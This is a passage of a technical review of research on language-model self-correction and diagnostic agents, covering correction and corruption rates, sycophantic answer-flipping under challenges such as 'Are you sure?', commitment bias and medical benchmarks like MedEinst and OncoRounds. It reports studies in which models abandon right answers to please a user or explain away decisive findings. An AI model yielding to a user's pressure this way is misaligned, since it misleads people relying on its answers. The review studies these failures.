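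Zhan and colleagues report accuracy before and after review but not how many answers changed in each direction, so their results don't give correction and corruption rates. GPT-4o is also an old model, but newer models still have trouble judging their own answers. *The Self-Verification Cliff* gave GPT-5.4-mini eight attempts at each of 86 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. At least one attempt was right on 54.7% of the problems, but when asked to choose its best answer, the model chose a right one on only 41.9%. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) reports that when models decided for themselves whether an answer needed revising, repeated correction broke more answers than it fixed.

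### Newer models sometimes gain

In *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, the most direct update of the GPT-4 result, Liu and Meng tested seven models on two sets of mathematics problems and one of commonsense questions. Repeated self-correction raised the accuracy of OpenAI's o3-mini by 3.4 percentage points and that of Claude Opus 4.6 by 0.6, and left o4-mini's unchanged. It lowered the accuracy of the other four, including GPT-5, which is newer than o3-mini and stronger on most tasks, so a more capable model is not necessarily better at reviewing its own work.

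In Liu and Meng's data, the models that avoided a loss were the ones that corrupted fewer than 0.5% of their right answers. To test whether the low corruption rate was the cause, they changed the prompt so that the model had to verify its answer before revising it. GPT-4o-mini's corruption rate fell from 2% to zero, and its 6.2-point loss became a 0.2-point gain. A 2% rate can lower accuracy by at most two points per round, so the original loss had presumably built up over several rounds. Models that already had very low corruption rates hardly changed.

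Telling the model to verify first takes little effort, and the experiment supports it well. The instruction stopped the review from doing harm, but the gain of 0.2 points means that GPT-4o-mini was still correcting almost none of its mistakes. Liu and Meng suspect that real gains would need changes in training. They also tried using the model's stated confidence to decide when to stop. This prevented the harm too, but asking for the confidence lowered accuracy by 3.8 points.

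*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* is more favorable to unaided review. It tested five models and found that, pooled across them, accuracy improved on every benchmark. The paper also gives the share of answers that changed in each direction, so the two rates can be worked out. These are the rates for multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level problems:

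| Model | Right at first | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers corrupted | Right after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 9.5% | 10% | 63% | 12.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.0% | 12% | 77% | 13.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 13.5% | 17% | 63% | 20.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 16.5% | 19% | 52% | 23.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.2% | 16% | 27% | 35.4% |

All five scores went up, although only the gains for DeepSeek and Flash Lite were statistically significant. Every model abandoned at least a quarter of its right answers, and four of them abandoned more than half. Scores still rose because the models had so few right answers to lose, as the break-even condition predicts. Liu and Meng's limit of 0.5% therefore applies only to models that start with high accuracy and correct few of their mistakes.

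These rates are not a good guide to easier exams, however. When a model gets only one question in ten right, many of its right answers are probably lucky guesses, and it will change a lot of them when it rechecks. Gemini 3 Pro started at 84% on the multiple-choice part of BBEH, a set of hard reasoning tasks. When it rechecked its answers, it changed only about 3.5% of its right answers to wrong ones and corrected 25% of its wrong ones, which raised its accuracy by about one percentage point.

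The largest gains came on logic puzzles in which the model had to find values that make a formula true. Such values are hard to find but easy to check, and one review removed an average of 66% of the errors. Checking a diagnosis against the recorded findings is less reliable. Several diseases may fit the findings equally well, as tension-type headache and GCA did in the failed dialogue, so a wrong diagnosis can pass the check.

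### Do stronger models correct a smaller share of their errors?

*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, by Yin Li, suggests that they do. Li collected wrong solutions to 500 of the harder school mathematics problems and asked each model to check its own solution and correct any errors.

| Model | Accuracy | Wrong answers corrected | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 94.0% | 5 of 30 | 6–35% |
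| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.4% | 45 of 168 | 20–34% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70.4% | 43 of 148 | 22–37% |

The strongest model corrected the smallest share of its errors, but it made only 30 errors and the intervals overlap, so the difference could easily be chance. Three old models are also too few to establish a trend. Li tested only wrong answers, so the experiment cannot show how many right answers the same prompt would have made wrong. In the version with up to three rounds of reflection, GPT-3.5 corrected 68% of its errors, Claude 61% and DeepSeek 20%. This limitation matters most there, because a prompt that changes so many wrong answers may well change many right ones too.

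The counts in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* don't show a consistent trend either. Gemini Pro was the most accurate of the five models on every question set. On BBEH problems with open answers, it corrected only 9% of its errors, against 14–24% for the other models, as Li would predict. But it corrected all its errors on the logic puzzles, and its correction rate on the two multiple-choice sets was near the middle or the top. Whether a strong model's remaining errors are hard to correct seems to depend on the task, so a better diagnostic model won't necessarily be worse at correcting itself.

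Li's results also show that how often a model notices its errors can differ widely from how often it corrects them. Claude 3 Haiku recognized only 15 of its 148 errors, but corrected 43 when it was told to check and fix them. Presumably it sometimes reached the right answer by redoing the problem, without finding the mistake. GPT-3.5 recognized 137 of its 168 errors and corrected 45. Both models had lower correction rates when they were told where they themselves had located the error. Li writes that such hints hurt all three models, but in the paper's own data DeepSeek's corrections rose from five to eight.

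A diagnostic agent may be unable to repair a problem that it reports finding in its reasoning. It may also change its diagnosis when someone makes it start again, even after reporting no problem.

### Giving up a right answer

GPT-4o mostly failed by approving what it had written. Models can also abandon a right answer when questioned. *Are You Sure?* (Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues, 2023) tested this in its FlipFlop experiment. Ten models answered questions from seven classification tasks, a simulated user challenged each answer, and the model confirmed or changed it. On average, the models changed 46% of their answers and accuracy fell by 17 percentage points.

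The wording made a large difference. After "Are you sure?", the models changed 25% of their right answers and 36% of their wrong ones, and accuracy fell by eight points. After "I don't think so, are you sure?", they changed 54% of their right answers and 69% of their wrong ones, and accuracy fell by 23 points. Neither sentence contains any information about the question. In both cases the models were more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one, so they could tell the two apart to some extent, but not well enough for the changes to improve accuracy. GPT-4, one of the steadier models, changed 10% of its right answers and lost six points. Laban and colleagues contrast this with students, who typically gain marks when they reconsider their exam answers.

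Very small models still behave much like those of 2023. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), asking "Are you sure?" made the two models switch from a right answer to a wrong one in 38% and 50% of cases. When their first answer was wrong, various kinds of pushback led them to the right one only 12–14% of the time.

Frontier models now differ so much that an average is a poor guide to any one of them. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) tested eleven, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. The researchers replayed each model's own answer, added a one-line challenge from a user and asked for the answer again. In a control, they deleted the challenge and left everything else the same, to separate its effect from the changes a model makes whenever it is asked again.

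On moral questions, which had no marked right answer, Opus 5 did not change its verdicts. GPT-5-mini's rate of changing its verdict rose 38 points above the control when the user stated the opposite opinion with some confidence, but only five points after a mild challenge that named no answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed the reverse pattern, with a rise of 13 points for the stated opinion and 22 for the mild challenge. A model that resists one kind of challenge may therefore give way to the other.

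Huang and Zhang also ran six of the models on arithmetic problems, where a change can be scored as right or wrong. Under the mild challenge, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave up wrong answers more often than right ones, by 65 percentage points. In the transcripts, it did this by recalculating. Its replies contained visible calculation 15% of the time without a challenge and 70–91% of the time under most of the civil challenges, and at least 84% of the recalculated replies ended with the correct answer. Haiku 4.5 usually gave a new answer without working anything out. When the user stated the opposite answer fairly confidently, it abandoned right answers more often than wrong ones.

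A count of changed answers would make these two models look similar, although one is correcting itself and the other is giving in. Sinha (2026) likewise notes in *SycoBench-600* that LLM assistants willing to change their answers do not necessarily change the right ones. For an agent reviewing a diagnosis, it is more useful to know whether it goes back to the findings before changing its mind. Sonnet's success may be hard to repeat in medicine, however, because a patient's record, unlike an arithmetic problem, often lacks some of the information needed to work out the answer again.

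A model is more likely to abandon a right answer when the challenge comes with an argument. In *Who Flips?* (Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues, 2026), models first wrote arguments for wrong options on exam questions. In a new session, the model answered the question and, if it was right, then read the argument for a wrong option. GPT-5.1 gave up 23% of its right answers. This rose to 30% when the prompt added that the model had written the argument itself in an earlier session. All seven models tested gave up more right answers when told that the argument was their own.

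This is close to what happens when an agent's self-critique is mistaken, because the retry prompt contains a fluent argument for the wrong diagnosis in the model's own words. Ordinary critiques will be wrong less often than the ones in this experiment, because the experimenters asked for wrong ones. Nikeghbal and colleagues also turned off the models' extended reasoning, as Huang and Zhang did for most of their models, whereas a diagnostic agent would normally have it on.

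Studies that challenge a model's medical answers usually add something to the challenge, such as a citation or a suggested answer. *SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) used mathematics problems and requests for medical advice. Plain objections produced the most changes from wrong to right, while objections with a citation produced the most from right to wrong. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) later showed that some of these objections named an answer and others did not. In its tests on small open models, naming an answer made the model 14 to 50 percentage points more likely to adopt it. "Are you sure?" and "I think this is migraine" are therefore different tests, though neither gives the agent a new fact about the patient.

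### What exam questions can and cannot show

Questions with fixed options are good for measuring whether a review changes answers and in which direction. Researchers can mark the answers exactly, test large samples easily, and compare two prompts on the same questions. A review prompt that lowers accuracy in these tests should not go into a clinic without further testing.

Correction is hard to measure in current models, though, because they make few mistakes. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis*, gave models 600 diagnostic cases from MedQA with all the information at once. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 94.1% right and GPT-5-mini got 95.5%. GPT-5-mini therefore made about 27 mistakes, too few to estimate a correction rate precisely.

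Multiple-choice options affect both the correction rate and the corruption rate. On a question with four options, a model that switches at random from a wrong answer has a one in three chance of landing on the right one. In an open-ended diagnosis, with hundreds of possible diseases, the chance would be close to zero. Exam questions can therefore make a correction rate look better than it would be in practice. They can also raise the corruption rate, because the wrong options can draw the model away from a correct answer. Huang and colleagues suggest this is why GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one review of commonsense questions, where the false options often seem relevant.

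Which effect is larger probably varies. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, four of the five models gained more accuracy on BBEH problems with open answers than on those with fixed options, and two of them lost accuracy on the fixed options. But the two groups contain different tasks, so the answer format may not be the cause. Neither group is medical, and Zhan and colleagues say their own study does not extend to open-ended clinical reasoning.

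Whoever writes an exam question has also done much of the diagnosis already, by choosing the findings that matter and including the right disease among the options. An exam version of the headache case would mention the patient's age and the pain on chewing, and would list GCA as an option. A model that missed it the first time could correct itself by reading more carefully. In the failed dialogue, careful rereading would not have been enough, because nobody had asked about the jaw.

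## Experiments on why a model keeps a wrong answer it has already given

A model may repeat a wrong diagnosis after a review because it lacks the information needed to correct it, or because the wrong answer already in its prompt keeps it from using that information. Comparing accuracy before and after the review does not show which explanation is right, so several groups have kept the question and the error the same and changed only whether the error is in the prompt, or who appears to have written it.

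### Seeing its own answer

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked models the same question twice. In the main experiment, Google's Gemma 3 12B first chose between two possible latitudes for a city, such as 16.8 or 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak. It was right about three-quarters of the time. The researchers calculated its confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the two options, so the model never stated a confidence that it could later read.

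The second prompt either showed the model's first answer or replaced it with "xx". It also included advice attributed to another model, with a stated accuracy that ranged from 50% to 100%. The advice agreed with the first answer, opposed it, or was blank. The researchers made up the adviser, which let them choose its answers and accuracy. They ran 2,000 questions through all 36 combinations.

Averaged over all kinds of advice, Gemma changed its answer 13.1% of the time when its earlier answer was visible and 32.5% of the time when it was hidden. When Gemma saw its answer and received no advice, it never changed it. Seeing the answer also raised its confidence in that answer by about 21 percentage points, although the answer contained no new information about the city. These rates don't measure correction, because they count every change, whether it replaced a wrong answer or a right one,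 and some of the changes with a hidden answer are random variation.

Kumaran and colleagues tested whether the model was simply copying the answer it was shown. They asked it which of two two-digit numbers was even, a task it always gets right, and displayed the wrong number as its own first answer. The model changed that answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when the displayed answer was its real, correct one, so it was reading the question again. It still kept an obviously wrong answer about a quarter of the time, though this average includes trials with misleading advice.

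In another version, the prompt attributed the first answer to a different model of similar size. The bias disappeared, with Gemma changing the answer 33.2% of the time when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden. Showing the answer made Gemma less likely to change it only when the answer was presented as Gemma's own. The comparison is imperfect because the prompt also said that the other model's accuracy was unknown, which is a reason to give its answer less weight.

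GPT-4o and o1-preview, an early reasoning model, had the same bias. On a harder version of the latitude task, o1-preview changed 18.1% of its answers when they were visible and 42.6% when they were hidden.

### Stubborn and easily swayed

Gemma and GPT-4o also gave far too much weight to advice that contradicted them. Suppose a model is 80% confident in option B, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time recommends A. By Bayes' rule, its confidence in B should become

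$$P(B \mid \text{advice for } A) = \frac{0.3 \times 0.8}{0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.2} \approx 0.63$$

The model should become less sure but keep its answer. When the first answer was hidden, opposing advice moved Gemma's confidence on average 2.58 times as far as it should have under this rule. In the example, its confidence would fall by 43 points instead of 17, to about 37%, and it would switch to A. Supporting advice moved its confidence only 1.1 times as far as it should have.

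Gemma even changed its answer in response to advice that carried no information. On a question with two options, an adviser who is right half the time is no better than chance, so an ideal reasoner would ignore it. When such an adviser disagreed and the first answer was hidden, Gemma changed its answer more than half the time if its initial confidence was below 77%.

One model can therefore be both stubborn and easily swayed, because seeing its own answer raises its confidence in that answer and seeing a contradiction lowers it. When nothing contradicts the answer, only the first bias operates and the model keeps its answer. Otherwise, the outcome depends on which bias is larger. The two nearly canceled in Gemma 3 12B, whose final confidence was only nine points too high when its answer was visible and the advice contradicted it. Under the same conditions, GPT-4o's final confidence was 25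 points too low, and it changed its answer 84% of the time.

This fits the two failures seen in tests of unaided review, where models approve wrong answers and abandon right ones after a bare challenge. For a diagnostic agent, it would mean that an approving self-critique makes the agent hold a wrong diagnosis more firmly, and that a critical one may make it abandon a right diagnosis even when the criticism is weak. But Kumaran and colleagues did not test self-critiques. Their questions had two or four options, the models gave no reasons for their answers, and the advice was only an option letter with a stated accuracy. A paragraph of clinical argument may have a different effect.

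The bias also makes confidence a poor guide to when an agent should stop revising. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) bases the claim in its title on a two-stage test in which models could decline to answer. After three rounds, an agent may report high confidence in a diagnosis mainly because it has given the same one each time.

### Finding an error and fixing it

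An older explanation is that models cannot find their own mistakes. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested this in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions by Google's PaLM 2 to tasks such as sorting words and tracking shuffled objects, and marked the first wrong step in each. They asked five models to find that step. The best, GPT-4, gave the right location 52.9% of the time, on tasks where people with no special training almost always agreed on the location.

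To test fixing separately, Tyen and colleagues gave PaLM 2 the true location of its mistake. The model went back to that step, wrote a different one and continued from there. It corrected between 18% and 44% of its wrong solutions, depending on the task. Going back to a randomly chosen step corrected 5–22%, so part of the gain came from trying again. They conclude that finding the mistake is the main bottleneck. That is probably right, but more than half of the wrong solutions in every task stayed wrong even when the model was given the location.

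The procedure also turned some right answers into wrong ones, because a solution can contain a wrong step and still end in the right answer. On shuffled objects, PaLM 2 corrected 43.9% of its wrong answers and made 6.7% of its right ones wrong. Tyen and colleagues calculate that this would raise accuracy from 50% to 68.6%, but lower it from 99% to 92.8%. At these rates, the procedure lowers accuracy if the model starts above about 87%. That threshold is rough because the 6.7% comes from only 45 right answers.

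A diagnosis can be wrong because of questions the model never asked, as in the failed headache dialogue, so there may be no wrong step to find.

### The same error under another name

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested whether models correct an error differently depending on who appears to have made it. It placed an identical error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply. In the simplest case, the question is 1 + 1 and the error is "The answer is 3." The model corrects this error when the user appears to have written it, but often just ends its turn when the error appears to be its own. This suggests that the failure isn't simply an inability to find mistakes.

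Tsui calls the difference the self-correction blind spot and measures it as

$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{P(\text{right answer} \mid \text{error in the model's own reply})}{P(\text{right answer} \mid \text{same error in the user's message})}$$

A model that recovers from 80% of the user's errors but only 40% of its own has a blind spot of 50%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without reasoning training. It was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4, one of the few commercial models that could be tested this way.

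Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. With its reasoning mode turned off, Qwen3-14B reached the right answer after only 12% of the errors in its own replies. Adding "Wait" raised this to 87%, slightly more than the 84% it reached with reasoning turned on. The model must already have been able to correct these errors, because "Wait" adds no arithmetic.

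Tsui traces the problem to training data. In ordinary datasets for teaching models to follow instructions, the typical example contains no word such as "Wait" or "However" that might signal a change of course, while in two datasets written by reasoning models it contains 30 or more. Training Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples written by reasoning models cut its blind spot by 76%. Reasoning models themselves had little or no blind spot.

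These results all come from errors that the experimenter planted. The result was much weaker for errors that models had made themselves. When Tsui presented these as the user's, the models caught only 4.3–10.8% of them. Every problem in the benchmark also starts from an error, so the results do not show how often "Wait" would lead a model to abandon a right answer.

Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, ran a similar comparison in a setting closer to an agent. The software around an agent labels each piece of text in the prompt with a role, such as the user, a tool, or the model itself. The researchers planted a wrong claim in the agent's own thoughts, for example that 5 × 16 is 96. They then added an identical copy as a user message, as a calculator's output, or as an entry in the agent's memory, and asked the agent to check its reasoning for errors. In the control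 condition, the agent got the same request without the copy.

A second model judged whether the agent explicitly rejected the claim. The most effective label produced a statistically significant increase in the rejection rate in ten of the 12 combinations of model and task, with gains of 23 to 93 percentage points. Nine of these gains remained significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. In the two combinations without a significant gain, the agents already flagged most of the errors without help.

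The extra copy alone does not explain the gain. A second copy inside the agent's thoughts raised Qwen2.5-72B's rate by seven points, while the copy in memory raised it by 53. General warnings did worse. Adding a warning to the prompt that previous thoughts might contain errors lowered the rate from 17% to 3%.

Flagging more errors did not lead to more right answers, however. These are the results for the two largest open models on arithmetic, with 30 problems each:

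| Where the wrong claim appears | Qwen flags it | Qwen's final answer is right | Llama flags it | Llama's final answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own thoughts only | 17% | 77% | 0% | 70% |
| Also in a user message | 43% | 87% | 60% | 80% |
| Also in a tool's output | 43% | 77% | 3% | 87% |
| Also in memory | 70% | 80% | 87% | 57% |

None of the differences in final accuracy was statistically significant. Even without a relabeled copy, both models usually worked out the right answer again without mentioning the mistake. Llama was least accurate in the condition where it flagged the most errors. Chen and colleagues suggest that an agent that commits to a replacement value sometimes chooses another wrong one. With only 30 trials per setting, though, the true effect of Llama's memory condition could be anything from a 33-point loss to a 7-point gain.

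An explicit rejection can still be useful in medicine. If an agent recovers from a false statement about a patient without saying so, the statement stays in the record, where a later step or a doctor may rely on it. But relabeling a false claim requires knowing which claim is false. The researchers knew because they had planted it, but a working agent would have to find the error itself.

The protection from an outside label is also fragile. By default, Qwen adopted a wrong claim from memory in only 3.3% of trials. Adding one sentence that told it to treat the memory as true and not verify it raised this to 70%. A developer who tells a diagnostic agent to trust its stored notes could easily cause the same problem.

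### When one finding changes the diagnosis

Unlike the experiments above, *MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses medical cases. It contains 5,383 pairs of cases covering 49 diseases. The two cases in a pair are nearly identical, but a change in the decisive evidence makes a different diagnosis correct. In one pair, a 22-year-old man who smokes has sudden stabbing chest pain, shortness of breath, a fast pulse and low oxygen. A relative has had a collapsed lung. In the first version, the man has also had a collapsed lung before, and the correct diagnosis is that he has another. In the second, he has instead had a clot in a deep vein, which points to pulmonary embolism, a clot that has traveled to the lungs.

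The main measure counts only pairs in which the model diagnosed the first version correctly. It is the share of these pairs in which the model gave the same diagnosis for the second version, where that diagnosis is wrong.

| Model | First version right | Kept the old diagnosis | Both versions right, out of all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.3% | 51.9% | 15.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.6% | 60.9% | 11.0% |
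| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.1% | 43.0% | 12.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 42.2% | 46.1% | 11.3% |
| Baichuan-M2-32B (medical) | 45.0% | 66.1% | 7.2% |

Across the 17 existing models and agents in the study, the rate ranged from 37% to 66%. Neither size nor medical training reliably protected them. The researchers argue that stronger models are more vulnerable because they have learned the typical patterns too well. But they also report no meaningful correlation between size and robustness, which fits their data better.

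They then examined how the reasoning failed. In about 35% of GPT-5's failures, its reasoning never mentioned the decisive finding. In 43% it mentioned the finding but analyzed it too little, and in 22% it explained the finding away, for example by inventing a mechanism that made it fit the old diagnosis. So GPT-5 mentioned the finding in roughly two-thirds of its failures. GPT-5 itself classified the failures and human experts checked a subset, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain.

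The cases also have limits. Four physicians reviewed 1,500 pairs and found 96.1% valid. But the originals came from a synthetic dataset, and the researchers chose patients for whom two diagnoses were almost equally probable. The models had to name one disease without ordering a test. A doctor seeing the young man with chest pain would keep both diagnoses in mind and order a scan, so some of these errors are less alarming than they look from the percentages.

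The models received each case separately, so when a model gave the old diagnosis for the second version of a case, its answer to the first was not in the prompt. That earlier answer could not have caused the repeated diagnosis, and hiding it could not have helped. The typical picture of the disease was enough to produce the same answer.

Discussion among several copies of a model did not help much either. Qwen3-32B kept the old diagnosis in 43.5% of pairs when working alone, and in 40.3% and 41.7% under two published methods of group discussion. Both methods also lowered its accuracy on the first versions. The researchers' own agent looks up evidence that distinguishes the candidate diseases and penalizes a diagnosis when expected findings are missing. It reduced the share of pairs in which the old diagnosis was kept to 38.3%, and to 33.8% after learning from 853 solved cases. It still diagnosed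 both versions correctly in only 24.2% of pairs.

### Which explanation fits

Four explanations are in play, and they predict different results.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing ability | The model misses the error whoever wrote it | Models caught few of their natural errors even when Tsui attributed them to the user | Models corrected planted errors far more often in a user's message |
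| Presentation of the text | A new label on the same words changes whether the model flags the error | The relabeling results of Chen and colleagues | Final accuracy hardly changed |
| Commitment to a choice | Seeing its own answer makes the model more confident and less likely to change | The shown and hidden answers of Kumaran and colleagues | The same wrong diagnosis appears in *MedEinst* with no earlier answer in view |
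| Gaps in medical knowledge | The error returns in every new attempt until someone supplies the missing fact | Models failed on separate cases in *MedEinst* | GPT-5 mentioned the decisive finding in most of its failures |

Presentation and commitment are hard to tell apart because a model recognizes its own text by the label. Both explain why Gemma's bias vanished when the prompt attributed its answer to another model. The rise in confidence favors commitment, since merely failing to inspect an answer would not make a model more confident in it. The distinction may not matter much to a developer, because either explanation is a reason to try a fresh attempt without showing the model its earlier answer.

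Missing ability probably explains more of the errors that matter in practice than experiments with planted errors suggest. A model would rarely make a planted mistake such as 5 × 16 = 96 itself, so it usually has the knowledge to correct it. Its own mistakes occur where its knowledge or reasoning is weak. If most natural errors are of this kind, models should catch few of them even when the errors appear to be the user's, which is what Tsui found. Tsui's errors were in mathematics and general facts, though, and the proportion caused by missing ability could be different in medicine.

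GPT-5's failures seem to come more from giving a known fact too little weight against a familiar pattern than from not knowing the fact. Missing knowledge is a poor explanation in the case of the man with chest pain, because any current model can state that a clot in a deep vein can travel to the lungs. Real gaps in knowledge are more likely for rare diseases, but *MedEinst* covers only 49 fairly common conditions.

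Reasoning training seems to help with only some of these problems. It largely removed the blind spot for planted errors, and DeepSeek-R1 flagged every wrong claim in a small test by Chen and colleagues. But o1-preview still favored answers it could see, and GPT-5 still kept the old diagnosis in half the pairs. The labeling problem is therefore likely to matter less in today's models than in the models these experiments tested, but an earlier choice or a typical pattern may still bias their answers.

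A medical experiment could separate the explanations more directly. Researchers could take the second version of each *MedEinst* pair and insert the old diagnosis as the model's own earlier answer, as a colleague's opinion, or not at all. If the model did worst with its own answer, commitment or labeling would be the cause. If it failed equally often in all three conditions, neither hiding the answer nor relabeling it would help.

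## Simulated cases in which evidence arrives in stages

In *MedEinst*, every model had the decisive finding in its prompt. An agent with a real patient starts with much less evidence, and more may arrive by itself or only when the agent asks for it. Several research groups have built simulated cases that release evidence in stages to compare a model's first diagnosis with its last. Two of these benchmarks seem to disagree, as the stronger models corrected most of their early mistakes in one, but models lost half of their initially correct diagnoses in the other.

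### Blood-cancer cases with data on request

*Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* tested 32 models on OncoRounds, a set of 20 difficult blood-cancer cases. A hematologist wrote the cases from scratch so that they were unlikely to be in the models' training data. Each case has three rounds. Round 1 is an outpatient visit with simple tests, round 2 adds scans and biopsies in hospital, and round 3 adds genetic results and the full treatment history. Within each round, the model requests one item at a time and receives only what it requests. It ends the round by giving a diagnosis, a list of alternatives and a treatment plan.

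Five copies of GPT-5 Mini marked each diagnosis by majority vote. A fully right diagnosis had to match the reference answer or an accepted synonym. The right family of disease without an important detail counted as partly right. The models completed 630 runs, with these results:

| | Fully right in round 3 | Partly right or wrong in round 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully right in round 1 | 151 | 156 | 307 |
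| Partly right or wrong in round 1 | 111 | 212 | 323 |
| Total | 262 | 368 | 630 |

The share of fully right diagnoses fell from 48.7% to 41.6%, although more evidence was available by the end.

The first diagnosis had only a moderate influence on the last. Runs that started fully right ended fully right 49% of the time, and the other runs did so 34% of the time. The researchers, however, see pronounced anchoring in these counts. They write that incorrect diagnoses persisted at "nearly twice the rate" at which correct ones survived, but their figures are 65.6% and 49.2%, a ratio of 1.3. The 212 diagnoses that stayed imperfect are nearly twice as many as the 111 that became right, but that is a different comparison.

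The models differed widely:

| Model | Imperfect at first, fully right at the end | Fully right at first, imperfect at the end | Fully right, round 1 to round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7 of 8 | 3 of 12 | 12 to 16, of 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6 of 6 | 5 of 14 | 14 to 15, of 20 |
| GPT-5.2 Reasoning | 4 of 8 | 2 of 11 | 11 to 13, of 19 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 9 | 6 of 10 | 10 to 4, of 19 |
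| Qwen3 Next 80B | 1 of 14 | 5 of 6 | 6 to 2, of 20 |

Only five of the 32 models ended with more fully correct diagnoses than they started with, and 22 ended with fewer. Gemini 3.1 Pro was one of the newest models in the study, so a recent release date does not guarantee improvement. However, the sample for each model is small. Claude Opus 4.5 corrected all six of its imperfect diagnoses, but the 95% confidence interval for its correction rate still extends down to 54%.

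### Fewer requests when the decisive data become available

The models made an average of 7.5 requests in round 1, 4.2 in round 2 and 1.8 in round 3. They obtained about 57% of the available data in each of the first two rounds but only 26% in the last, when the genetic results that define many blood cancers were released. Fifteen percent of all requests were for items that became available only in a later round.

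Models that obtained more of the available data were more accurate overall, with a correlation of 0.69. This doesn't show that asking for more would make a given model more accurate, because a better model may both ask more and interpret the answers better. The pattern also has clear exceptions, since Kimi K2 Thinking made three requests per round and scored 59% overall, while GLM 4.7 made nearly twice as many and scored 50%.

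The researchers conclude that the main limitation is a failure to seek information rather than a lack of medical knowledge. Their experiment can't establish this, because they never gave the models the complete record. If a model still missed the diagnosis with every result in its prompt, better requests for information would not be enough.

### A more precise answer in every round

Many of the losses in OncoRounds are not changes from a right disease to a wrong one. In one case, the reference diagnosis for round 1 is myelodysplastic syndrome, a bone-marrow disorder that can turn into acute myeloid leukemia (AML). For round 3, it is relapsed or refractory AML with myelodysplasia-related changes, a complex karyotype (many chromosome abnormalities) and adverse risk. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the right diagnosis in round 1. In round 3, it gave therapy-related AML with a complex karyotype and myelodysplasia-related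 changes. It correctly identified the disease as leukemia, but it gave the wrong subtype and left out the risk rating, so its diagnosis counted as having deteriorated.

Of the 29 models that were right about this patient in round 1, 26 lost their full mark by round 3. The same happened to 26 of 29 models in a case of multiple myeloma and 18 of 19 in a second case of AML. These three cases account for 70 of the 156 losses. In a case of chronic leukemia that had transformed into a lymphoma, the reference answer hardly changed between rounds, and none of the 30 models that were right in round 1 lost its full mark.

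Many of the imperfect diagnoses were incomplete rather than completely wrong. Models gave only 73 completely wrong diagnoses in round 3, so at least 139 of the 212 persistent errors and at least 83 of the 156 losses must have been partly right at the end. The number of completely wrong diagnoses fell from 107 in round 1 to 42 in round 2, then rose again in round 3. New evidence thus corrected many serious early errors, but part of this gain disappeared in round 3, which had the fewest requests and the strictest standard.

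The missing details can matter, since doctors choose treatment for these cancers partly by subtype and risk. But some omissions look minor. In the second AML case, Gemini 3 Flash answered "Relapsed Acute Myeloid Leukemia with FLT3-ITD mutation". It received partial credit because it left out the official subtype, heart failure and a blood clot in the lungs.

For these reasons, 34% and 51% are not correction and corruption rates as defined by the earlier formulas, which assume that each case has one right answer throughout. The researchers write that models anchored on an initial level of detail, not on wrong disease categories. This is a much milder problem than misdiagnosing giant cell arteritis as a tension headache.

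### Good reasoning and wrong diagnoses

Seventeen of the models showed their reasoning in full, and Claude Opus 4.6 graded it on a ten-point scale adapted from one for doctors' notes. In 91% of cases the reasoning scored at least six, the usual threshold for high quality, although average accuracy across all 32 models was only 56%. According to the abstract, reasoning scores "decorrelated from accuracy", but the results section reports a correlation of 0.56, meaning that models with higher reasoning scores tended to be more accurate. With 17 models, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from roughly 0.1 to 0.8, so its strength is uncertain.

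The data support the narrower claim that a high reasoning score is a poor guarantee of a correct diagnosis. The same grader looked for errors such as anchoring and premature closure and found them in only 8.8% of cases. It judged the reasoning against the information available to the model at the time, and the researchers did not count incomplete workups or wrong diagnoses as errors. A model could therefore reason well about the data it had but never request the test that mattered. A model that checks only whether its own reasoning is coherent would probably approve most of these answers.

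The grader may also have favored models from its own family, since Claude models received three of the four highest reasoning scores. The researchers checked a random sample of 50 grades themselves.

### Exam cases revealed piece by piece

In MINT, a benchmark by Fang and colleagues, models receive evidence without having to ask for it. The benchmark contains 1,035 cases from five sets of medical exam and teaching questions, including the 600 MedQA cases that GPT-5-mini answered almost perfectly when it saw everything at once. A language model divided each case into short pieces, typically about eight plus the question itself, and the software sent them one at a time to each of 11 models. In the main test, the models saw the question and the answer options first. They were told to wait until they had enough information, but they could answer at any point and change the answer later.

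More than 55% of first answers came within the first two turns. Med42-70B, a model trained for medicine, answered 99.9% of the cases after seeing only the question and the options, before it had any information about the patient. GPT-5-mini did this in 5.9% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 3.7%.

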